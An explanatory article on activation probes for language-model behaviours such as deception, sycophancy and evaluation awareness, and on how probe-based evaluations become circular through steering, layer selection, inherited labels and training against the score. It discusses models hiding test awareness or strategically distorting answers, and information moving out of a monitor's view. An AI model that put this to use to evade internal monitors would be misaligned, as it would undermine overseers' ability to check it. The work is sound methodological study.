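# Scoring a language model's behavior with its own internal probes: validity and circular evaluation

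## What a probe score is and why people use one

A probe score is a number that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity, rather than its text, to estimate how strongly some property is present. The property can be a behavior, such as deception or sycophancy (siding with the user against the truth), or a state, such as awareness of being tested or an emotion. AI companies use these scores to flag dangerous requests, and researchers use them to study what a model represents but doesn't state. The technique is older than language models, and *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces it to neuroscience, where researchers trained classifiers to predict, from a person's brain activity, features of what they saw or read.

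A probe score can be a real measurement, or it can be circular, meaning that its definition fixes or favors the result whatever the model does. Readers need to know how a score was produced to tell which it is.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of processing stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The small model used in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) produces activations of 2,048 numbers at 29 successive depths for every token.

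A single number in the list rarely means anything recognizable. Together, the numbers locate a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and points from deceptive replies may tend to lie on one side of points from honest ones. A direction is an arrow through that space. Most of this research assumes that a model often represents a concept along a direction. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) adopts this working assumption under its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis. A probe is a simple classifier or direction, fitted on activations, that turns them into a score.

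A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives two sycophantic replies with activations (6, 6) and (2, 6), and two candid replies with activations (1, 3) and (1, 1). The sycophantic pair averages (4, 6) and the candid pair (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives a difference-of-means direction, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a vector of length one, (0.6, 0.8).

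Suppose a fifth reply has the activation (6, 2). Its score is its projection, the distance it reaches along the arrow, which is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2. To interpret this score, we compare it with those of the earlier replies. The sycophantic replies average 7.2 and the candid ones 2.2, with a midpoint of 4.7, so the new reply falls slightly on the sycophantic side.

A trained linear classifier also projects activations onto a direction, but it finds that direction differently. Training finds the weights that best separate the two groups, which depend on the scatter within each group as well as the averages. A least-squares classifier fitted to the same four activations gives the direction (3, 16). The first number in each activation gets little weight because it varies a good deal between the two sycophantic replies.

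| Reply | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Least-squares score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | (6, 6) | 8.4 | 114 |
| Sycophantic | (2, 6) | 6.0 | 102 |
| Candid | (1, 3) | 3.0 | 51 |
| Candid | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 19 |
| New reply | (6, 2) | 5.2 | 50 |
| Midpoint between the groups | | 4.7 | 71.5 |

The two probes give conflicting results for the new reply, although both come from the same four examples and classify them perfectly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why using a distinction from neuroimaging. The difference of means is a "pattern", which shows where activations move when the concept changes. The classifier's direction is a "filter", the direction that best detects the concept. In their model, the filter is the pattern multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, a table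 of how the activation values vary together. The two directions match only when activations vary equally and independently in every direction.

Most studies that train a classifier use logistic regression, which adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression learns from every training activation, so it can separate groups that are hard to tell apart by their averages. But when there are far more dimensions than examples, some direction nearly always separates the training groups. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested. Success on the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe works, and it has to be tested on examples that weren't used in training.

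Researchers usually grade a probe on such held-out examples by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose someone checks the fifth reply against the facts and finds it sycophantic. The three sycophantic and two candid replies then form six pairs with one reply of each kind. The difference-of-means score orders all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1. The classifier scores the new reply (50) just below one candid reply (51), so it orders five pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Neither figure would count in a real study, because four of the five replies were also used to build the probes. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold between "sycophantic" and "candid".

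### One reply or a whole model

A reply has many tokens, each with its own activation, so a probe needs a way to combine them into one number for the whole text. The simplest linear probe described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) projects each token's activation onto the probe's direction and averages the results. Other probes use only the last token or the highest-scoring one, or learn how much weight to give each token.

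Papers often average such numbers over hundreds of prompts and report the average as a property of the model. The average can hold steady while scores for individual replies shift in opposite directions, and two measures can agree on averages yet disagree on nearly every case. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) encountered the second problem in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six models they tried, projection on that direction separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A second language model then judged whether the replies showed any awareness of a test.

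For the models whose training stages could be compared, both the probe's AUROC and the judged awareness rose after the first stage of fine-tuning. But across individual prompts, the rank correlation between probe score and judge score was weak, never reaching 0.19, and a random direction did better than the probe in four of the six models. A reader who saw only the averages would have wrongly concluded that the probe could pick out the replies in which a model voices suspicion.

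### Why researchers look inside

The most obvious reason to use a probe is that it takes little computation, because it reuses activations the model has already computed. The alternative is an output judge, a person or a second language model that scores what the first one writes, and a judge model as large as the one it watches can double the computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) matched the performance of medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a saving of more than 10,000-fold against the classifiers they compared, and their work informed probes that now run in Gemini. A probe can also serve as a first filter, as in the system that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes, where a probe screens all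 traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation.

A probe can also predict a model's behavior before the model starts its answer. The activation at the last token of a prompt draws on the entire prompt, and the model begins its answer from it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes that a probe at this point cannot simply pick up what the model has already committed to saying, because the model has written nothing yet. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), probes for whether a model would refuse or comply did poorly through most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end, before any visible reasoning. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the last prompt token to predict whether the coming response would be safe. On one Llama model,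 it reached an AUROC of 0.983 against language-model judges' verdicts. It still reached 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it was doing more than detecting harmful requests.

The most ambitious reason to use a probe score is that activations may show what the text does not. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes the common premise of the safety work that a model's verbal answer may be unreliable or strategically distorted while its activations still contain the relevant information. Probe scores would be most valuable in such cases, but they are also hardest to check there. Heidari and colleagues' judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The models may have registered the test without saying so. But the test prompts and the ordinary conversations came from different collections, so the probe direction may have responded partly to other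 differences between them. We cannot tell from the probe score alone which explanation is right.

### Three behaviors in one model

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) ran the same tests on both kinds of direction. They built five probes each for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations (where a mistake could do serious harm) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. For deception, they took 306 true statements and made two versions of each, one following an instruction to be honest and the other following an instruction to be deceptive. They cut the last five words, so that the statement could still turn out true or false, and fitted the probes only on the words that remained. Because those words were identical in both versions, any difference in their activations had to come from the instruction.

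They then scored held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, and examples from elsewhere.

| Behavior | Best AUROC, same kind of data | Best AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (same answers, different instructions); 0.706 (role-play with different answers) |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic claims) |

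The drop is smallest where the new examples keep the format of the training examples. A perfect score in the middle column is therefore weak evidence of how the probe would perform in use. Even 0.774 overstates how well the high-stakes probe would work as an alarm. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught about 5% of the high-stakes ones.

Bajwa and Poesio also used the directions for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, while the model runs. They measured the effect in two ways. In the first, they steered the model as it processed a transcript free of the behavior, then asked it whether the behavior was present and compared its probabilities of "yes" and "no". They scaled the result so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the full gap between transcripts with and without the behavior. In the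 second, the steered model wrote a reply, and a language-model judge rated it from 1 to 10.

On the real conversations, the strongest push along the difference-of-means direction for high stakes moved the yes-or-no measure by 1.34, more than the full gap, but the judge's rating of the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. The mismatch was reversed for sycophancy. At one steering strength, the judge's sycophancy rating for replies to arithmetic claims rose from about 1 to 9.42, while the yes-or-no measure fell below zero and the replies became much less coherent. Each rating averages 24 replies, and nobody compared this judge with human raters, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The broad disagreement between the two measures is harder to dismiss because it recurs across behaviors.

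### What the same score can support

People use a probe score to support three claims that need different evidence: that the activations contain information about a concept, that the model uses this information, and that the model behaves accordingly.

A high AUROC on held-out examples supports the claim of presence, provided the labels don't come from the model's activations. Ivanova and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a probe, which must predict features "defined independently from the system". Presence is a modest claim. A powerful enough classifier could identify objects from signals in the eye, which neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", but nobody would infer that the eye recognizes objects. Ivanova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which probes recovered a property that researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs.

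A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés, which may represent an applicant's gender without gender affecting its decision. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing it, for example by steering, and seeing what happens. Bajwa and Poesio's yes-or-no results provide this kind of evidence, but only for the model's verdict on a transcript.

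Evidence about a model's behavior has to include what the model did. Li and colleagues run two separate probes on a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. The probe for harmful requests returns 0.998, the probe for unsafe responses returns 0.069, and the model declines. Both scores are right, but someone who had only the first, under a name like "harmfulness score", could easily have reported a dangerous model when the model had recognized the harmful request and refused it.

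In measurement theory, a score needs two properties before it can support any of these claims. The first is reliability, which means that the same model and text should get nearly the same score if someone rebuilds the probe. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points varied considerably, especially nonlinear ones. A difference-of-means probe has no random start, but a new set of examples will still change it. The labels can be unreliable too. When Li and colleagues had three language models judge responses in their sycophancy scenario, average agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so such labels give a probe a rather noisy target.

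A probe score is valid if it measures what its name says. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probes show how a score can measure something else instead. A sycophantic reply repeats the user's claim, but so does a candid reply when the user is right. Bajwa and Poesio made honest agreements 29% of the candid training examples so that a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would make errors. They did not measure how well the finished probes separate honest agreement from sycophancy, and they acknowledge that the AUROCs may partly reflect repetition of the user's claim. A probe that detected only this repetition could give the same reply the same score every time without measuring sycophancy.

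## How to recognize a circular evaluation

In a circular evaluation, the way researchers defined the metric fixes or favors the result, so the score depends less, or not at all, on what the model does. A sycophancy probe that responds to repetition has a different problem. It measures the wrong thing, but its score still depends on the model's behavior.

A reader can recognize most circular evaluations by asking whether the metric could have come out differently if the behavior had not changed. Suppose a team edits a model and reports that its sycophancy score fell from 5.2 to 0. If the score would have fallen to 0 even with the edited model siding with mistaken users as often as before, the drop is no evidence about sycophancy.

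Circularity can be a matter of degree. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues distinguish analyses whose assumptions completely determine the result from the more common kind, whose assumptions only distort it. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023), Rubinov calls an analysis circular if it accepts a hypothesis because of a test that would almost always accept it. Rubinov ties this to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, which holds that a result supports a claim only if the test had a real chance of contradicting that claim.

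### Why an edit fixes its own score

The plainest case needs only two lines of algebra. Write h for an activation and v for a direction of length one, so that the probe score is the projection h·v. Steering adds α times v to the activation, and the new score is

(h + αv)·v = h·v + α(v·v) = h·v + α,

because a vector of length one has a product of 1 with itself. Removing the direction, which researchers call projecting it out, subtracts (h·v)v from the activation and leaves

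(h − (h·v)v)·v = h·v − h·v = 0.

Neither line refers to sycophancy, the text or the model, so the score rises by exactly α, or falls to exactly zero, for any v, including one made from shuffled labels or random numbers.

The edit also changes the score of a second probe with a different direction u of length one, by α(v·u), which is α times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The table shows how much of the change can carry over to a second probe, using the fifth reply from the earlier two-dimensional example, which has activation (6, 2). The edits use the difference-of-means direction, v = (0.6, 0.8).

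| Edit | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Least-squares score | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 2) | 5.2 | 50 | 3.6 |
| Add 3v | (7.8, 4.4) | 8.2 | 93.8 | 3.6 |
| Remove v | (2.88, −2.16) | 0 | −25.9 | 3.6 |

The least-squares classifier put this reply on the candid side of its midpoint, 71.5, before the edit and well on the sycophantic side afterwards. The cosine between the classifier's direction and the edited direction, v, is 0.90, so most of the push carried over automatically, and the shift shouldn't be presented as confirmation from a second probe. Only the direction at a right angle to v, in the last column, is unaffected. Anyone who offers a second probe as a check should therefore report its angle to the edited direction.

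The same formula makes a random direction a poor control when the outcome is the probe's own score. Suppose researchers steer along a random direction, find that the sycophancy score barely moves, and conclude that their sycophancy direction is special. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.02, so the score would have barely moved whichever fixed direction they had used to compute it. If they had scored the random direction along itself, they would have seen the full rise of α. A random direction is a useful control when researchers compare what the model writes when steered along each direction.

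All this is exact only at the edited layer. Each later layer applies nonlinear steps to the edited activation and adds its output to a running total. That total carries the added vector forward, but later layers may amplify it, cancel it or respond in other directions, and most models also rescale activations along the way. A score read several layers later is therefore partly an empirical finding, but it is still not independent of the edit, since much of the rise may be the original vector passing through. If a method edits every layer and reads the score after each edit, the edits determine the score at every layer.

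### Measuring along the edited direction

Researchers found this problem in word embeddings before they found it in large language models. A word embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding with 300 numbers per word, learned from Google News articles. The embedding completed the analogy in their title with "homemaker".

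To measure such bias, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. They used the main axis of the ten differences as a gender direction and measured a word's bias as its projection on that direction. For a whole embedding, they averaged the size of this projection over words that ought to be neutral. The average for 327 occupations was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

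Projecting occupations onto the line from "she" to "he" started out as a real measurement, because how the line was built didn't guarantee that the projections would agree with people's judgments. When crowd workers rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then used the gender direction to remove the bias. They subtracted each neutral word's projection on that direction and rescaled the result to length one. They also adjusted gendered pairs, so that a neutral word like "babysit" would be equally far from "grandmother" and "grandfather". The average projection of the neutral words is now zero because each word's projection was subtracted. A related measure, which compares a neutral word's distances to the two members of a pair, is also zero. They end their proof of this by noting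 that it "follows trivially from the definition".

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" also uses human judgments to test its edit to a word embedding. The embedding generated analogies to "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150. A majority found a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the edit and 6% after. Human judgment makes this much better evidence than a projection onto the gender direction, but the edited direction still influenced which analogies the workers saw. The procedure ranked word pairs by how nearly parallel their difference was to the difference between "she" and "he". After the edit, the difference between "she" and "he" lies entirely along the gender direction, and the difference between two neutralized words has no component along it. By the paper's formula, a pair such as "nurse" and "surgeon", which workers had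 marked as a stereotype, now scores zero and cannot make the list, however strongly the rest of the embedding associates "nurse" with women.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined the rest of the embedding. They took the 500 words that were most male-biased before the edit and the 500 that were most female-biased, then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort their edited embeddings into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested how well it predicted the original gender bias of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

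| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation of a word's original bias with its share of male-biased neighbors | 0.741 | 0.686 |

The edit had removed one direction out of 300 and left most of the similarities between words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had described this kind of indirect bias themselves, and noted that they had no ground truth for measuring its removal.

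Gonen and Goldberg's results could have shown that the bias was gone, even though they took their gender labels from the original projection and so also relied on the gender direction. If the edit had really removed the associations, the accuracy of the clusters and the classifier would have fallen towards 50%. Their choice of the most biased words is a more serious limitation, because recovery should be easiest for those words. They also repeated three established tests that use lists of names and topic words instead of the projection. Male and female names still differed significantly in their associations with career and family, with mathematics and the arts, and with science and the arts, although the last result was borderline (p = 0.047). These findings refute the claim that the embedding no longer contains gender bias, which a projection of zero had seemed to support, but they do not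 prove that an application built on the edited embedding would discriminate.

An evaluation is circular if it adds a sycophancy direction to a language model and then reports a higher sycophancy probe score as its result. Researchers can avoid this by measuring success by something the edit doesn't set. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), researchers steered models towards or away from calling an external tool and compared each model's action with the one it took unsteered. For each benchmark, they used 100 examples that hadn't been used to train the probe or compute the steering direction, and chose them so that the unsteered model always did the opposite of what the steering pushed for. Steering that changed only the probe score would have counted as a failure.

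When a behavior is less clear-cut than a tool call, a judge has to rate the text. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do interpretability research, has a judge model rate three replies to each prompt: one unsteered, one steered, and one produced with a random push of the same size. The judge sees the replies in shuffled order, labeled with neutral letters, so it can't favor the steered reply simply for being steered. The random push shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would produce.

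### Choosing layers or examples on the test data

Circularity can also arise when nobody edits the model. If researchers use the test results to make choices such as which layer and token to read or which prompts to keep, the reported score partly reflects luck in the test data. Neuroscientists call this "double dipping". *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics, defines it as using the same data to select a question and to answer it, and traces warnings about it back to the 1940s.

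In the classic demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used brain scans of people judging either whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They wanted to know whether activity in one brain region revealed the object's category and the task. They first used all the scans to select the voxels (small cubes of tissue) that responded differently between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It decoded both category and task with more than 90% accuracy. The test scans had already helped select the voxels, so the test was not independent, though it looked like a proper held-out test.

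Kriegeskorte and colleagues then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equally good results. The test scans had already helped to choose the voxels, so the analysis had kept voxels whose noise happened to agree between the two halves. When they chose voxels without the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but they could still decode object category with about 75% accuracy. The original figures gave no way to tell that the task result was entirely an artifact and the category result was a real effect with an inflated size.

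Of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since a claim might not depend on the distorted figure. But they point out that circularity "beautifies results", which makes them easier to publish.

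Researchers may be tempted to select layers by their results, just as they are with voxels. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the two usual ways of choosing a layer: trusting a rule of thumb that the middle layers are richest in information, or training a probe at every layer, and often every token position, to see which does best. A full sweep can make a concept seem detectable even when every probe is guessing. With 100 test examples, half of them positive, a guessing probe's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 32 independent guessing probes will average about 60%. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation over 32 layers is smaller, but sweeping over token positions adds many more chances for a high score by luck.

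Choosing a probe's layer on a third set of data, separate from the training and test sets, keeps that choice from inflating the test accuracy. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for fitting probes and steering with them, uses 64% of its examples for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. It picks the layer with the best validation accuracy and reports that layer's test accuracy. Researchers who use cross-validation to save examples have to repeat the whole choice inside each split. If a paper reports a figure "at the best layer" without saying which data was used to pick the layer, the figure is best read as an upper estimate.

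Choosing examples can bias an evaluation as much as choosing layers can. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a study in which researchers find no overall change in the firing of a group of neurons after a manipulation. They then split the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find a significant difference between the subgroups. A neuron that fired unusually little at first, partly by chance, tends to fire more the next time whether or not the manipulation had any effect. For the same reason, prompts that researchers pick for their high probe scores tend to score lower on a second measurement.

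### Labels from the prompt or the judge

The easiest way to label examples for a probe is by the procedure that produced them. Researchers tell a model to be deceptive, label everything that follows "deceptive", and train a probe on it. If they then test the probe on new examples labeled the same way, a high score shows that it can recover the instruction. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, which did much worse on role-play, were trained on labels of this kind. The model hadn't deceived anyone in the training examples, because the researchers had supplied the words. The labels would have been the same even if the model had been unwilling to follow the instruction.

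*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) calls a label "provenance-inherited" when it comes from the way the example was produced. Such a label can be correct and still be useless for validation if the production process also left marks on the surface of the text. To detect this, the paper proposes measuring validation power, which is how much better an instrument could do than one that uses only surface form. When validation power is close to zero, even perfect agreement with the labels does not validate the instrument. The paper proposes this for language-model judges, but the reasoning applies equally to probes.

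Labels from a judge can have the same weakness, as an audit in *PRISM* (2026) shows. The audit examined a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem published in 2025 to detect whether Qwen3-32B was aware of being tested. A language-model judge had marked the sentences in Qwen's reasoning that showed this awareness, and the probe learned to recognize them from activations averaged over each sentence. The probe was 95.1% accurate on the test set. The audit then trained a classifier on the same sentences using only word counts, and it was 96.5% accurate. It relied most on the words "test", "hypothetical" and "testing".

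The judge read the same words that the model processed to produce the activations, so a probe could match the judge by detecting vocabulary, even if the model had no internal awareness. In discussing circularity, Rubinov argues that studies often test a new idea against a "strawman", a rival so weak that almost anything beats it, when they should test it against everything already known. Here the strawman was chance accuracy, and the word counter is a more meaningful baseline.

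The audit also found overlap between training and test data in the released code. Of 685 positive test examples, 194 appeared word for word in the training set, and for 676 of the 1,370 test examples, the training set contained the other version (real or hypothetical) of the same prompt. The word counter still reached 96.0% after the auditors removed both kinds of overlap, so the overlap doesn't explain its success, though it could have inflated the probe's score. The original study's main finding was that steering along the probe's direction changes how often the model complies with requests. *PRISM* treats that as a separate claim, which word counts can't refute.

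These studies lack an independent label, meaning a record of the behavior obtained without using the probe, its training data or its direction. For deception, researchers could get one by checking the model's statement against something it had answered correctly when it had no reason to lie. Where no such label exists, they can at least report how well a text-only classifier does on the same examples. Even with independent labels, a perfect score on held-out examples doesn't show what the probe responds to, as *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) proves with a simple construction.

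### Two unvalidated instruments

Many papers cite agreement between a probe and a language-model judge as support for one or the other. *Curveball Steering* (2026), for example, uses a judge to score traits such as humor and rudeness in steered replies from 0 to 100, and reports that classifiers reading the model's activations performed similarly. Such agreement is reassuring if somebody has checked at least one of the two against the behavior itself. Otherwise they may agree because both are responding to something else.

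Judges do make errors that a probe could share. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), researchers steered a small Gemma model towards "evil" and saw the judged amount of evil rise. When they read the replies, they found that the early part of the rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge, a larger Gemma model, had wrongly marked as evil. An "evil" probe built from examples that were also gloomier than their counterparts would have agreed with the judge, even though neither was measuring evil.

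Such errors are more likely when the models used share a background. *MetaSteer* (2026) observes that steering studies typically rely on a single strong model as judge, and that the judge's model family sometimes also supplied the training or evaluation data. That family's preferences can then influence both the steering direction and the judge's verdict. Adding more judges only partly solves this. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, notes that agreement among judges shows reliability, not validity, because every judge may have the same bias.

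For INFUSE, three people therefore labeled 219 cases without seeing any judge's verdict. After correction for chance, a single GPT-4o-mini judge's agreement with them was only 0.527 out of a possible 1, and it missed a substantial share of the attacks they considered successful. A human check was more favorable to the judge in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), where one annotator reviewed a sample of steered replies and the judge's labels were 94% accurate by that standard. However, the annotator followed the judge's own label definitions, so the check covers only how well the judge applied them, and any errors the annotator made remain in the standard.

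Agreement with a judge that has passed such a check can support a probe's validity, but that support is about as strong as the check itself. Validating a probe is harder when researchers use it to verify a model's self-reports, since there may be no human label for a model's internal state.

### Training or selecting on the score

Researchers sometimes include a probe score in a model's training objective, so that training rewards a lower score. The score would then fall whether training removed the behavior or only moved the relevant information to where the probe doesn't read it, so a lower score can't show which of these happened.

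Gonen and Goldberg's paper also contains an example of this, an embedding that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch in 2018 instead of editing a finished one. The training objective pushed gender information into a single coordinate, which users could then discard, and kept neutral words at right angles to the gender direction. The method worked by the projection measure, but most of the gender information was still recoverable. Gonen and Goldberg could predict the original gender bias of new words with 96.53% accuracy, compared with 98.65% for an ordinary embedding trained on the same text. Clustering matched gender in 85.6% of cases, down from 100%.

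A score can come to define success, as the history of this measure shows. Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the projection as one indicator of bias, and Zhao and colleagues made eliminating it the goal. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) uses "circularity" for this larger loop, in which an evaluation gradually changes what a field means by the property it evaluates. The paper distinguishes the loop from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. Goodhart's law assumes that the property stays fixed while the measure stops tracking it, whereas in the loop the meaning of the property shifts to match the measure.

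Selection works like a weaker form of training. A team that makes ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest deception score has optimized that score, even if it was never part of a training objective. Researchers therefore need a measure that influenced neither the training nor the selection. A record of the model's behavior is best. A new probe is weaker evidence, but it is more convincing if researchers train it from scratch on the finished model's activations, because the information may no longer lie along the old direction. Gonen and Goldberg did this with word embeddings, training their classifier on the finished embeddings.

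### Legitimate uses of a circular metric

A score that an edit fixes in advance can still be useful for checking that the edit took effect. If researchers add 3v at some layer and the score there doesn't rise by 3, their code has a bug. The edit may have reached the wrong layer or the wrong tokens.

It is also the right measure when the claim concerns only the representation. Gonen and Goldberg grant that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found a perfect way to remove the gender direction from neutral words, and a projection of zero is enough to support that claim. But the claim has to be worded narrowly. "The embedding contains no information about gender" is also a claim about the representation, and a new classifier refuted it without refuting the narrower claim that the embedding has no component along the gender direction.

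*RAPTOR* shows how to report such a metric alongside an independent one. Gao and colleagues steer with a rule that reads the probe's current output and solves for the smallest push that will bring the probe's probability for a concept to 0.9999, or to 0.0001 to remove the concept. They then report how often the probe's output ended up in the target range, which was 100% of the time for all four concepts in both steering directions.

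The algebra above makes this result almost inevitable. The push is the solution to the probe's own equation, so any linear probe would succeed under this rule, including a useless one. Gao and colleagues call the measure "probe-target success" and write that it doesn't guarantee good results in the generated text. In an example from their appendix, the model was steered towards hate speech but produced a sentence about how understanding diverse perspectives makes for a more inclusive society.

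The experiment compared the paper's own method with GCS, an earlier way of building a steering direction, and used the same rule to set the steering strength for both. The model answered 100 neutral prompts for movie reviews, three times each. To measure what steering did to the text, a language-model judge rated the replies without being told which method had produced them.

| Judge's rating (1 to 10) | Unsteered | GCS | RAPTOR |
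|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the target sentiment | 1.74 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| Overall steering success | 5.61 | 5.76 | 6.05 |

The judge's ratings could have shown no effect or favored GCS, so they provide a kind of evidence that the 100% success rate does not. They also suggest a much smaller effect. The sentiment rating rose by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale when steering completely controlled the probe's output. The rating for overall success is hard to interpret because unsteered replies already earned 5.61. The averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every condition produced a valid reply, so they may not hold for prompts where steering produced invalid replies.

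## Building the direction: how prompts, layers and processing choices set the score

Building a difference-of-means probe requires choosing which contrasting prompts to use, which tokens to average, which layer to read, and how to summarize the results in one number. Each choice can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. These changes can be large enough that researchers studying evaluation awareness, a model's awareness of being tested, have reached conflicting conclusions using almost the same method.

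The method comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They paired questions, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated, with each of two opposite answers and built a difference-of-means direction from the two sets. They scored the direction on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark that labels each prompt as testing or deployment (ordinary use). They tried six sets of contrasting examples on one Llama model, and the AUROC at each set's best layer ranged from 0.642 to 0.829.

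Two later studies applied the method to models of different sizes. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that awareness grows predictably with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and did not find this pattern. The best AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest Gemma 2 model to 0.586 in the largest, and it went up and down with size in Qwen 2.5.

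### The contrasting prompts

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe's results depend on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 prompt pairs, each of which produced one direction. The task text within each pair was byte-identical, so any difference between the directions could only come from the framings. Noël used each direction as a probe on the same 400 benchmark prompts.

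The table shows three of the pairs, scored on four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is watching the session. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 across layers, and the last column gives the score's correlation with the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
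|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a busy application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Someone who wrote the first pair would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, but would report the opposite if they had written the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

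Correlations over four points can be extreme by luck or make a trend look steadier than it is. The −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three scores are within 0.002 of each other. To check for luck, Noël split the benchmark prompts into random halves 20 times and computed each pair's slope on each half. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after the usual correction for using only half the prompts. So for these four models, each prompt pair produces a largely stable trend. The correlation's sign also changed with the prompt pair in two other families, Qwen3 (−0.622 to +0.999) and OLMo-2 (−0.843 to +0.995), although most pairs gave a positive correlation in both.

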